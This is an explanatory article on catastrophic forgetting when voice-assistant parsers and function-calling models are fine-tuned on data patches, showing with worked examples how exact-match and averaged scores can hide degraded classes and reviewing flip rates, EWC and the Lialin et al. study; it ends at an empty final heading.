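# Catastrophic forgetting in continual fine-tuning: why aggregate exact-match scores can hide degraded classes

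## What happens when a deployed model is fine-tuned on new data, and how is it scored?

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier data when a neural network trains on new data. It is a practical problem for anyone who runs a product on a machine-learning model, because the model has to be updated as the product changes. A common way to update a model is fine-tuning, which means training the existing model on more examples instead of building a new one from scratch. The fine-tuned model can be better on average but worse at particular kinds of request, and the team may miss this depending on how it scores the old and new models.

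A voice assistant uses a semantic parser to turn a user's request into a structured command with labelled parts. *Continual Learning for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Lialin, Goel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Call Mary", in which the requested action, or intent, is *call*, and a parameter of that action, or slot, is *contact*, with the value *Mary*. Real requests are often more complex. *Semantic Parsing for Task Oriented Dialog using Hierarchical Representations* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents TOP, a public dataset of 44,783 annotated requests about navigation and events, in which an intent can sit inside a slot. "Driving directions to the Eagles game" becomes a tree in which the destination of a request for directions is itself a request to look up an event.

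Assistants that run on language models now tend to produce function calls. *Spoken Function Calling* (2026) explains that the function name corresponds to the intent and the arguments correspond to the slots. For example, the Android assistant in *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (Rezagholizadeh and Samiee, 2026) places a call by producing the function `phone_call` with the argument `number`.

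### Why new data come in patches

A class here is any labelled category in the output, such as an intent or a slot, and TOP has 61 of them. Class frequencies vary widely because people ask for some things far more often than others. Lialin and colleagues count 13,214 examples of the most common class, the date-and-time slot, but only one example each of the two rarest, an intent for negation and a slot for groups. Production systems can have hundreds of classes in a single domain, and most of the problems occur in the many rare ones, which have too few training examples for the parser to handle them well.

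A random sample of live requests may contain very few examples from a newly added domain (*Active Learning for New Domains in Natural Language Understanding*, 2018), so a team that wants to fix a rare class has to find or write examples and have people label them. The result is a data patch, a small batch of new training examples concentrated on a few classes. A patch meant to improve navigation will be full of routes and destinations and contain nothing about music or news. Sometimes a team needs a patch because the right answer has changed. Gaddy, Kouzemtchenko and colleagues (2020) studied that case in *Overcoming Conflicting Data when Updating a Neural Semantic Parser*, where some of the old labels are now wrong and interfere with the update.

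Once the team has a patch, it can add the patch to all the old data and train a new model from scratch, or it can fine-tune the model in service (the old model) on the patch alone to get an updated model. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning*, call both options naive and describe retraining from scratch as current industry practice. Retraining is safer than fine-tuning on the patch alone, but it is slow. Lialin and colleagues needed an hour and a half on one GPU to train a parser on TOP, which has about 30,000 training examples, but an assistant's own dataset can have millions, and training can then take weeks. For an extreme case, a parser covering 100,000 skills, about as many as Amazon's Alexa had in 2020, Li, Qu and Haffari (2021), in *Total Recall*, roughly estimated that training would take more than 138 days on a single-GPU machine. A company would use more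 machines, which would shorten the wait but not lower the cost by much.

Fine-tuning a model on one or two thousand new examples is far cheaper than retraining it. Lialin and colleagues put the saving at about 90% for their best recipes. Fine-tuning is also cheaper for large language models. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that companies must keep updating deployed models rather than repeatedly retrain them.

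People still train parsers, even though a general language model can follow a list of intents in its prompt, mainly because trained parsers are faster and cheaper. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared RoBERTa, a fine-tuned classifier, with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model used without fine-tuning. RoBERTa was 11.8 points more accurate on a benchmark of air-travel requests, and the two were level on a much broader benchmark. RoBERTa typically answered in 2.4 milliseconds and the language model in 981.

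### Catastrophic forgetting

The problem with fine-tuning on new data alone has been known since 1989, when McCloskey and Cohen ran an experiment that French (1999) describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. Its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training and to 1% after ten, and by the fifteenth round it got none of them right. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually, and the network's forgetting was called "catastrophic" because of this difference.

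French traces the cause to shared weights, the single set of numbers in which a network stores everything it has learned. Training on the old examples adjusts these weights until they give the right answers. Training on new examples then adjusts the same weights again, without checking whether the old answers are still right. Even a small set of new examples can change the weights enough to do damage. One can't simply stop sharing the weights, because sharing also lets a network generalise to examples it has not seen.

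*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) notes that large language models also forget. In its experiments, though, the old facts were sometimes still in the model after fine-tuning, and removing one direction from each weight update brought them back. This helps someone trying to repair a model, but until it is repaired, the user's request still fails, and on a test the answer is marked wrong whether the knowledge is hidden or erased.

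Rezagholizadeh and Samiee tested FunctionGemma, Google's 270-million-parameter model for function calling, on fifteen phone functions, including calls, text messages and screen brightness. It got 29.3% of the requests right. A version fine-tuned on a different, partly overlapping set of seven functions got 17.2% on the same test. They suspect that the fine-tuned version tended to call the functions it had just been trained on, such as opening the Wi-Fi settings.

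The standard remedy is to mix old examples in with the new, and this helped with their own models. When they fine-tuned FunctionGemma on their fifteen functions alone, it scored 60.2% on Google's seven. Training on both datasets together raised that score to 82.3%, with no loss on the fifteen. The mixed model was still eight points below the version specialised for Google's seven.

### What is new about the new data

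Researchers classify updates by what they add. A data-incremental update adds only more examples of classes the model already handles. A class-incremental update adds new classes, which the model must tell apart from the old ones. *When More Data Hurts* (2022) gives the example of a developer who extends a cooking assistant to other household jobs. In task-incremental updating, the model learns a series of separate tasks, and it is always clear at the time of use which task an input belongs to.

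van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, compare the task-incremental case to learning several musical instruments, since a player always knows which one is to hand. Forgetting is then avoidable by design, because one could keep a separate network for each job. No such escape exists when every request arrives through the same microphone. Their scheme has no data-incremental type as such. The nearest is what they call domain-incremental learning, where the problem stays the same and the inputs shift, as when someone who can already drive learns to drive in snow.

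Deployed products usually face the data-incremental case, and the company normally still has the old data. Verwimp and colleagues cite a calculation that storing ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, costs 66 cents a month, while training a model on it once costs $500. Li and colleagues argue, however, that privacy will often stop a company from keeping its users' requests, and they design their method around a small memory of saved examples. That is surely right for some products, but researchers now assume limited access to old data by default, for reasons that have little to do with products. Verwimp and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on forgetting and related topics from four recent conferences, and all but three limited how much old data a method could store. Much of the published work on forgetting therefore solves a harder problem than the one a product team has.

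In the data-incremental case, the classes do not change, so the team can also run the old and updated models on the same test set (labelled inputs kept out of training) and compare their results class by class.

### How the scores work

Most work on parsers first reports exact match, the share of test inputs for which the whole output equals the reference output. *Deliberation Model for On-Device Spoken Language Understanding* (2022) gives the example of a request for a "Jacques" station. If the system hears "Jock", the output counts as wrong even though the intent and structure are right. The best parser that Gupta and colleagues tested on TOP got 78.5% by exact match and 90.2% by a score that gives credit for correct parts.

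Exact-match scoring is strict because a command with one wrong slot may well do the wrong thing, but it can also penalize errors that no user would notice. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee's best model scored 76.5% exact match on their fifteen functions, but every error was the omission of an optional setting that the phone fills in by default. When they stopped counting those omissions as errors, the score was 100%.

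Exact match belongs to a whole input, and an input usually contains several classes at once, so scoring a single class takes other measures. Suppose that a location slot should appear 50 times in the test set. The parser produces it 40 times, and 30 of those are correct. Its precision, the share of what it produced that was right, is 30/40, or 75%. Its recall, the share of what it should have produced that it got right, is 30/50, or 60%. F1 combines the two:

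F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A parser that tagged every word as a location would have perfect recall for locations but very low precision, so its F1 would be low.

A team can also score groups other than classes. A slice is any group of test inputs that the team scores separately, whether chosen by class, topic, language or desired behaviour. All requests in Spanish would be a slice, as would all requests the assistant should refuse.

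There are two common ways to average many scores into one. A micro average gives every input the same weight, so common classes dominate it. Exact match over a whole test set is a micro average. A macro average scores each class separately, then gives every class the same weight, even the rare ones. The two averages can differ widely. In ATIS, the air-travel benchmark that Rodrigues and Vas used, about 71% of the test requests have the same intent, a question about flights. A program that always answered "flight" would be right about 71% of the time, but its macro-averaged F1 (macro-F1) over the 26 intents would be about 3%. The fine-tuned RoBERTa had an accuracy of 95.9% but a macro-F1 of only 63.1%. A much simpler word-counting classifier had a slightly lower accuracy, 95.2%, but a higher macro-F1, 68.0%. Which model is better depends on how much the rare intents matter.

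A macro average can also hide a failing class. On CLINC150, the broader benchmark in the same comparison, RoBERTa's macro-F1 was 92.0%, above its accuracy of 89.1%. The test set has 5,500 inputs, including 1,000 requests that fit none of the 150 intents and that the classifier should mark as out of scope. RoBERTa caught only 58.1% of these. They make up nearly a fifth of the inputs but count as only one of 151 classes in the macro average, so the failure barely lowers the score.

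Every one of these scores is also an estimate, because a different set of test inputs would have given a slightly different number. The standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. The standard error is the standard deviation that a score would show if the team drew the test set again and again. For a share of correct answers *p* on *n* independent inputs, the formula is

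standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a parser gets 80% of 10,000 test inputs right, its score has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. Each input counts as 1 or 0, so the standard deviation of those values is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, or 40 points, and dividing by √10,000 = 100 gives 0.4 points. About 95% of test sets that size would give a score within 0.8 points of the parser's true rate. F1 has no formula this simple, and researchers usually estimate its standard error by resampling the test set, a method known as the bootstrap. Scores for rare classes are less precise because they rest on fewer test inputs. With 100 inputs instead of 10,000, the same 80% has a standard error of 4 points.

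## How can exact match rise while some classes get worse?

Exact match over a whole test set is a weighted average of the scores of its classes, and each class's weight is its share of the test inputs. The old and updated models take the same test, so the weights stay the same, and the overall score changes by

change in exact match = sum over classes of (share of inputs × change in class score)

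This holds when every input belongs to exactly one class. It means that a loss in a small class barely changes the total, and a modest gain in a larger class can more than offset it.

Suppose that a team fine-tunes a parser on a data patch for class B and tests both models on 10,000 queries.

| Class | Queries | Right before | Right after | Score before | Score after | Effect on total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
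| B (target of the patch) | 1,000 | 500 | 650 | 50.0% | 65.0% | +1.5 |
| C | 200 | 160 | 140 | 80.0% | 70.0% | −0.2 |
| All others | 8,800 | 7,340 | 7,340 | 83.4% | 83.4% | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,000 | 8,130 | 80.0% | 81.3% | +1.3 |

Exact match rises by 1.3 points while class C gets 10 points worse. Requests in class C now fail 60 times in 200, up from 40. But C makes up only 2% of the queries, so its loss lowers the total by just 0.2 points, half the total's standard error of 0.4 points. That loss would be undetectable in the overall score even if B had not improved. Whether C's own drop could be due to chance is a separate question. Lialin and colleagues warn that a big improvement in several classes can raise exact match just enough to hide some degraded ones.

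A macro average also hides C's loss. Over the three groups, it rises from 71.1% to 72.8% because B gained 15 points and C lost only 10. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows that a macro average of this kind equals the accuracy the model would have if all classes were equally common. Macro averaging only changes the weights in the average, so gains in one group can still cancel losses in another.

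### How large a loss can a gain hide?

In the example, B gained 150 right answers, so C could have lost 150 of its 160, falling from 80% to 5%, and exact match would still have been 80.0%. B is five times as large as C, so each point B gains offsets five points lost in C. More generally, if a class with share *w* loses *L* points while everything else adds *G* points to the total, exact match still rises as long as *L* is less than *G*/*w*.

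The team sees only the net gain, though, and usually wants to know how bad things could be given that number. The limit comes from counting errors. The updated model gets 1,870 queries wrong, and C has only 200 queries, so every one of them could be among the failures. A rise from 80.0% to 81.3% is therefore compatible with C having gone from 80% to zero, provided that the other classes improved enough to compensate. If *a* is the class's old score and *e* is the updated model's overall error rate, all written as fractions, then

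largest possible loss = the smaller of *a* and *e*/*w* − (1 − *a*)

Here *e* is the error rate after the update, which equals 1 minus the old exact match minus the gain. A larger gain therefore leaves a little less room for hidden losses, but any class whose share of the inputs is no larger than *e* can still fail completely. For example, a model that scores 95% could be getting every query wrong in a class that makes up 5% of the test set. A typical update will do much less damage than this worst case, but the overall score doesn't rule it out.

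The arithmetic is harder for parsers because one query usually contains several classes. A query with an intent and three slots counts towards four classes, so the shares add up to more than 100% and the sum counts the same failure several times. A team can avoid this by grouping queries by something each has exactly one of, such as the outermost intent. The formula then holds for those groups, but it doesn't measure changes in individual slots. The formula doesn't work for F1 scores, because precision depends on how often each model produces a class, and that can change with the update.

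### Positive and negative flips

A second way to break down the change needs no classes. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a test input that goes from right to wrong after an update a negative flip, and one that goes from wrong to right a positive flip. Inputs that both models get right, or both get wrong, add the same amount to both scores. So

change in exact match = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

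where both rates are shares of all test inputs. The only conditions are that both models answer the same inputs and that every output counts as simply right or wrong. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, give the example of a model that gains one point of accuracy by correcting 6% of the cases and breaking another 5%.

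Flips can cancel within a class as well as between classes. In the example above, the model got 7,340 of the other 8,800 queries right before the update and 7,340 right after it, but not necessarily the same ones. The update may have broken 380 of them and fixed a different 380. If C had 20 negative flips and no positive ones, and B had 150 positive flips and no negative ones, the whole test set would have 400 negative flips and 530 positive ones, still a net gain of 130. Scoring each class separately would show C's loss but not the 380 newly broken queries among the other 8,800.

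Some of this churn happens even when the training data do not change. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences went each way, the negative flip rate was about 5.2%. Separate training runs tend to produce a similar number of errors, but on different inputs. Starting from the old model's weights, as fine-tuning does, did not eliminate negative flips in their experiments.

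Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that a newly broken input is often worse than an old failure, even if the total number of failures stays the same or falls, because one piece of knowledge can't replace another. A model that forgets one US president doesn't make up for it by learning a different one. New errors can also mislead users who have learned when to trust a system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who has learned that a system is reliable for elderly patients. An update raises the system's accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors for elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting it for them.

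Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game. Crowd workers labelled boxes as defective or not, with help from an AI adviser that was right 80% of the time. They could accept its label, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no reward. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers got an adviser that was 85% accurate but made a new kind of error. They did worse than workers whose adviser never changed, because they had to relearn when to trust theirs. The result suggests that something similar could happen with voice assistants, but the game penalised errors heavily, and the errors followed a simple pattern, such as blue squares, that workers could learn. People may have a much vaguer idea of when their voice assistant fails.

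Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. Yan and colleagues divide the number of negative flips by all *N* test inputs. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides it by the number of inputs that the old model got right. If there are 400 negative flips on 10,000 inputs, and the old model got 8,000 of them right, the first rate is 4.0% and the second is 5.0%. Dividing the first rate by the old model's accuracy gives the second. Bansal and colleagues use a compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's right answers that are still right. It equals 1 minus the second rate, or 95% here.

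The first rate, which divides by all examples in the class, is the one that fits the formula for the change in exact match. The second, which divides only by the examples the old model got right, is more useful for weak classes. If the old model got only 20% of a class right and the update breaks all of those, the first rate for that class is 20% and the second is 100%. Since rare classes often start out weak, a paper that reports a negative flip rate should say which one it means.

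The first rate also can't exceed the updated model's error rate, which makes it hard to compare updates whose error rates differ. Cai and colleagues therefore divide the rate by the updated model's error rate, which gives the share of its errors that are new. In the example, that is 400 out of 1,870, or about 21%. Yan and colleagues compare the rate with the one expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. A query would then flip from right to wrong with probability 0.80 × 0.187, or about 15%, so the actual 4.0% is roughly 27% of the expected rate.

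None of these rates is enough to judge an update. As Yan and colleagues point out, a team can bring the negative flip rate to zero by keeping the old model. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes a milder version of this problem, where protecting the old classes can leave the model worse at learning the classes an update adds.

A negative flip can also occur without any loss of ability. Harmon and colleagues give the example of two models that guess at random on questions with two possible answers. Each is right half the time, so a quarter of the questions go from right to wrong. In studying multiple-choice tests, they subtract an estimate of such lucky guesses. Guessing matters much less for parsers, since a model is very unlikely to produce a whole command correctly by luck.

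### Damage inside outputs that were already wrong

Exact match can also miss a loss even when no gain offsets it. An output that is already wrong scores zero, so its score cannot fall when the output gets worse.

Suppose someone asks for directions to a football game by a route without tolls. The old parser gets the destination right but misses the instruction about tolls. The updated parser misses both, so the user now gets directions to the wrong place. Exact match counts both outputs as failures, so the score does not change and there is no negative flip.

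Exact match can hide a large loss in a single slot. Suppose 200 queries contain a destination. The old parser gets the whole output right for 160 of them. In another 35 it gets the destination right but makes a mistake elsewhere, so its recall for destinations is 195/200, or 97.5%. If the update breaks the destination in those 35 queries and changes nothing else, recall falls to 80%, but exact match does not change. Exact match computed separately for each class of query would not change either, because the 35 queries already counted as failures, so one has to score the slot itself to see the loss.

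Exact match can also hide improvements. If an output has two errors, fixing only one leaves its score unchanged. A patch that makes a slot much better may therefore seem useless until the parser also gets the rest of those queries right.

Cai and colleagues measured flips in parts of an output as well as in whole outputs. On TOP, they broke each parse into labelled spans, which are stretches of the query with their intent or slot labels. A parse with three of its four spans right scores 75% by spans and zero by exact match. In all three parser updates they tested, new errors made up a somewhat larger share of the wrong spans than of the wrong parses. We would expect this if exact match misses some of the damage, but the two shares have different denominators and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect. A span score over the whole test set also averages over all labels, so it can still hide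 a decline on a rare slot.

For language models, *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) proposes counting every case in which the updated model is wrong and its answer differs from the old one. This includes cases where both answers are wrong, because users may have found ways to work around a familiar mistake. The count would include the broken destination, but also a failed parse that had improved and still had one error, so a team using it on parsers would need another measure to tell the two apart. *MUSCLE* offers one for tasks with no single right answer, such as summarisation. It scores how similar each model's output is to the reference, then counts the inputs on which similarity falls and averages the size of the fall. The same approach would work for parses if the score gave credit for correct parts.

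### How continual-learning research measures forgetting

One might expect research on forgetting to have settled on measures that avoid these problems, but its usual measures are averages too. They come from experiments in which a model learns a series of *T* tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the model on every task after each stage of training and record the results in a table, where *R*(*i*, *j*) is the accuracy on task *j* after the model has learned task *i*. Two of their measures bear on forgetting:

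average accuracy = the mean of *R*(*T*, *j*) over all *T* tasks

backward transfer = the mean of *R*(*T*, *j*) − *R*(*j*, *j*) over the first *T* − 1 tasks

Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks, from just after the model learned each one to the end of training. A negative value means the model has, on average, forgotten.

*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania et al., 2018) measures forgetting on a task as the model's best earlier accuracy minus its final accuracy. If accuracy on the first of four tasks goes from 70% to 80%, then to 60% and 50%, forgetting is 30 points, while backward transfer shows a loss of 20. The paper averages forgetting over all the earlier tasks, and a task that has improved counts as negative, so it can offset a loss on another.

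All of these measures start from the accuracy on a task, which pools every class in that task. The drop for a single task uses that accuracy directly, while average accuracy, backward transfer and average forgetting also average across tasks. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, each of 20 tasks has five classes of image. If one class in an early task lost 40 points and nothing else changed, the accuracy on its task would fall by 8 points and backward transfer by about 0.4. If the other four classes in the task also gained 10 points each, none of these measures would show a loss.

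Averages are a reasonable choice for comparing training methods. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) leaves forgetting measures out of its main results and treats average accuracy as sufficient, partly because a model that never learns a task well has little to forget. But a product team has to decide about one update, and its users encounter particular classes. Chaudhry and colleagues define forgetting for a "task (or label)", so the team could apply their definition to each class. With only an old and an updated model to compare, the drop for a class is its old score minus its new one, and the team can look at those drops before averaging them.

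Researchers still mostly report averages, which can hide large differences between tasks. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) observes that work on continual learning measures progress almost entirely by accuracy and its decline across tasks. In *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (September 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned six language models on 15 tasks in sequence with a method meant to reduce forgetting. For one run with Qwen3-4B, they report an average forgetting rate of 6.0 points across the 15 tasks. Their full table of scores shows that emotion classification fell from 81 to 68, while film-review sentiment classification rose from 87 to 88.

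They give less detail on general knowledge, which they tested with nine subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They define forgetting there as the drop in accuracy after fine-tuning, pooling the questions from all subjects, and their main results group the subjects into only three categories. With their method, Llama3-3B's accuracy on science, technology and mathematics rose by 0.8 points on average, or about six more right answers out of 711. The published figure would be the same if the model had lost 15 right answers on the 154 physics questions, nearly 10 points, and gained 21 in mathematics and computer science.

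## What did the study that counted degraded classes find?

Counting the classes that got worse prevents gains in some classes from canceling losses in others. Lialin and colleagues did this for voice-assistant parsers, though they mainly wanted to know whether fine-tuning on a data patch could match full retraining in a fraction of the time. In the first version of their study, released in October 2020, they measured forgetting with an average that gives common classes more weight. They counted degraded classes in the March 2021 rewrite, *Update Frequently, Update Fast*.

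The study's parser is small and old by 2026 standards. It reads the request with BERT, a language model from 2018, and outputs the parse tree as a string of labelled brackets. A pointer network copies words from the request into the tree, so the parser doesn't have to generate them.

### How they imitated an update

Lialin and colleagues made their own patches from two public datasets, TOP and SNIPS. TOP contains nested requests about navigation and events. SNIPS has about 15,000 training requests on subjects such as weather, music and restaurants. Each SNIPS request has only one intent, and its slots never contain other intents.

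For each experiment, the researchers chose one fairly uncommon class, moved most of its training examples into a patch, and kept everything else as the old data. In the Path 99 split, for example, they moved 99% of the examples with a slot for the route of a journey, which left 15 in the old data. They trained the old model on the old data and then updated it with the patch. They kept at least a few examples of every class in the old data, so no patch introduced a class that the parser had never seen.

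| Split | Target class | Dataset | Examples left in old data | Examples in patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Event 95 | slot: name of an event | TOP | 60 | about 1,100 |
| Path 99 | slot: route of a journey | TOP | 15 | about 1,500 |
| Organizer Event 95 | slot: organiser of an event | TOP | 15 | 301 |
| Get Location School 95 | intent: find a school | TOP | 9 | 171 |
| Get Weather 95 | intent: ask about the weather | SNIPS | 95 | about 1,800 |
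| Served Dish 90 | slot: dish a restaurant serves | SNIPS | 25 | 230 |

This setup reasonably imitates a team that has noticed a weak class and collected examples of it. But the patch and the test set come from the same dataset. In practice, examples that a team writes itself may look less like what users say, in which case the gains would be smaller. The study also doesn't cover updates that correct old labels, which Gaddy and colleagues examined.

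A patch for one class also contains examples of others, because a request that mentions a route usually mentions a destination too, and perhaps a time. Lialin and colleagues expected this overlap to reduce forgetting, since the parser continues to train on the common classes while it learns the target. The overlap protects rare classes much less, because they may not appear in the patch.

### Tree-Path F1

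They needed a score for a single class to see whether the target class had improved, so they devised Tree-Path F1 (TP-F1), which compares the paths in two parse trees. Each path runs from the outermost intent down to one slot value, or to an intent that has no slots.

The paper's example is the query "When should I leave for my dentist appointment at 4 pm". The outermost intent asks for a departure time and has two slots, an arrival time and a destination. The destination is itself a request to look up an event, with slots for the event's name ("dentist") and category ("appointment"). The tree therefore has four paths, which end at the arrival time, the destination as a whole, the event's name and the event's category.

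If the parser gets only the name wrong, the path to the name is wrong, and so is the path to the destination, because the destination's value is the whole nested request, including the name. Two paths are correct out of four predicted and four expected, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1/2, while exact match is zero.

The score for a class uses only the paths that contain it. In this example, one wrong word lowers the scores of four classes. The name slot scores zero because its only path is wrong. The destination slot scores 1/3 because only one of its three paths, the one to the category, is correct. The lookup intent and the outermost intent both score 1/2.

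A wrong outermost intent does even more damage because it breaks every path in the tree, so every slot in the query scores zero even if the parser labelled it correctly. This makes a count of degraded classes harder to interpret. Five degraded classes could be five separate problems, or one intent and the four slots that usually appear under it.

In return, TP-F1 can detect new damage in parses that were already wrong, which exact match misses.

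### Ways to limit forgetting

Lialin and colleagues assumed that the team still has all its old data, so the simplest remedies reuse some of it.

Replay mixes a fixed random subset of the old data with the patch. TOP has about 31,000 training queries, so replaying 10% of the old data adds roughly 3,000 old queries to the new ones. Sampling instead draws from all the old data throughout training, but picks new examples more often than old ones. At a 10% setting, the parser sees about a tenth of the old data in each pass.

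The two methods can have quite different effects on a rare class. If the old data contain 15 examples of a class, a fixed 10% sample will include none of them about a fifth of the time (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21), and the parser may then get no examples of that class during the whole update. If the method instead draws a new sample for each pass, a class missing from one pass can appear in the next.

Two other methods limit how far the weights can move. Both add a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Move Norm, which Lialin and colleagues introduced, penalises the overall distance between the new weights θ and the old ones:

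Move Norm penalty = λ × √(Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and the sum runs over all the weights. A drawback is that the penalty restricts every weight equally. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, tested a similar penalty on networks that learned a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. With the same constraint on every weight, the network forgot less of the first task, but it couldn't learn the second one properly.

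Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), makes the important weights harder to move than the others:

EWC loss = loss on new data + (λ/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

The penalty acts like a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most to the old task. The stiffness *F*ᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output probabilities respond to a small change in that weight. It is the squared gradient of an output's log-probability with respect to the weight, averaged over the old inputs and the outputs the model would give for them. With this penalty, the network in the digit experiment learned the new task and kept the old one.

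Lialin and colleagues describe EWC differently. They print the penalty as

λ × √(Σ (*F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old))²)

and state that *F* is, in theory, the inverse of the Fisher values. This is the wrong way round. For Kirkpatrick and colleagues, *F*ᵢ is the Fisher value itself, and it acts as a precision, meaning the inverse of a variance. If *F* were the inverse, the springs would be stiffest on the weights that matter least, and the important ones would be free to move. The error probably didn't affect the experiments, because in practice Lialin and colleagues used squared gradients from training on the old data. Those approximate the Fisher values, not their inverse.

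The printed formula also puts *F* inside the square. If one weight is ten times as important as another and both move by the same amount, the first contributes ten times as much to the penalty in the original formula, but a hundred times as much to the sum under the root in the printed one. The root also changes how the penalty pulls weights back. The original pulls harder the further they move, while the printed version pulls just as hard after a small move as after a large one in the same direction. The printed version may be only a slip of notation, and other researchers on dialogue systems used the standard form at the time. *Continual Learning for Natural Language Generation in Task-oriented Dialog Systems* (2020), for example, combines replay with EWC and multiplies each squared change by *F*ᵢ. The stated reason for using both is that a small store of old examples doesn't constrain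 the model enough by itself.

Lialin and colleagues estimated *F* by averaging the squared gradients over the whole of training, because by the end the loss is so flat that the gradients carry little information. They found that this worked much better than an earlier fix. But it changes what *F* measures, because a large gradient early in training shows that a weight mattered while the parser was learning, which isn't quite the same as the finished parser depending on it.

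The way EWC's Fisher values are computed can affect the results. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) notes that the original EWC paper doesn't explain how to compute them, and compares five ways researchers have done it. Popular software libraries sum the gradients over a batch of examples before squaring, so opposing gradients cancel. On a simple test with handwritten digits, this shortcut worked as well as the exact calculation, but only with a penalty strength, λ, that was orders of magnitude larger. On a harder image test, accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 83.4% with the shortcut and 84.9% with the exact values. A team therefore can't simply copy the λ values that Lialin and colleagues used, which were 100 for ordinary EWC and 1,000 for a stronger variant.

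### How well the updates worked

The table below gives each parser's TP-F1 for the target class, followed by its exact match on the whole test set. "Best recipe" is the combination of method and amount of old data that scored best on that split.

| Split | Old model | Retrained from scratch | Best recipe with old data | Patch alone | Patch with EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Event 95 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.50 / 0.76 | 0.62 / 0.79 |
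| Path 99 | 0.19 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.63 / 0.81 | 0.30 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.78 |
| Organizer Event 95 | 0.35 / 0.81 | 0.60 / 0.82 | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.23 / 0.78 | 0.52 / 0.80 |
| Get Location School 95 | 0.15 / 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.81 | 0.62 / 0.80 |
| Get Weather 95 | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.59 / 0.67 | 0.65 / 0.83 |
| Served Dish 90 | 0.81 / 0.92 | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.59 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.91 |

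Fine-tuning on the patch alone lowered exact match in all six splits. The largest drop was 25 points, with the weather patch. SNIPS requests have only one intent each, so that parser had trained on about 1,800 weather requests in a row. EWC reduced the damage in five of the six splits, but exact match still ended up below the old model's in all six. A team that looked only at exact match would have rejected all twelve updates, so no loss is hidden in these cases.

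In four of the six splits, the patch alone also made the parser worse at the class it was meant to improve, including event names, where the patch had 1,100 examples. One likely reason is that every query in the patch contains the class, so the parser learns to produce it where it doesn't belong, which lowers precision. TP-F1 also requires the whole path to be right, so a parser that has forgotten the intent around a slot gets no credit for the slot.

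Adding old data solved most of this problem. On Path 99, the target class's score rose from 0.19 to 0.63, almost matching the 0.64 of the parser retrained from scratch. In all six splits, the best recipe's exact-match score was within a point of the retrained parser's.

On the three splits with the smallest patches, of about 300 examples or fewer, the best recipe did better on the target class than retraining. When a parser is trained from scratch on TOP, the 180 school requests are scattered among 31,000 others, while fine-tuning concentrates on them. This fits a later finding in *When More Data Hurts* that performance on a small set of new symbols often fell as the rest of the training data grew, although class imbalance was not the only cause.

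The size of the advantage is less certain. Lialin and colleagues picked the best of many combinations for each split, so the best result partly reflects luck. They also flag two of the three splits, Get Location School and Served Dish, for high variance. The advantage is also limited to the target class. On exact match, the best recipe tied with retraining on two of the three splits and was a point behind on the other.

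Get Location School also shows that exact match can miss a large change in one class. The old model scored 0.15 on school requests and the retrained one scored 0.65, yet both had an exact match of 0.82. The class makes up about 0.6% of TOP's training queries. If it is as rare in the test set, getting half of its queries right instead of wrong would raise exact match by only 0.3 percentage points. A loss of the same size would be just as hard to see in the exact-match score.

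### Speed, and what did not help

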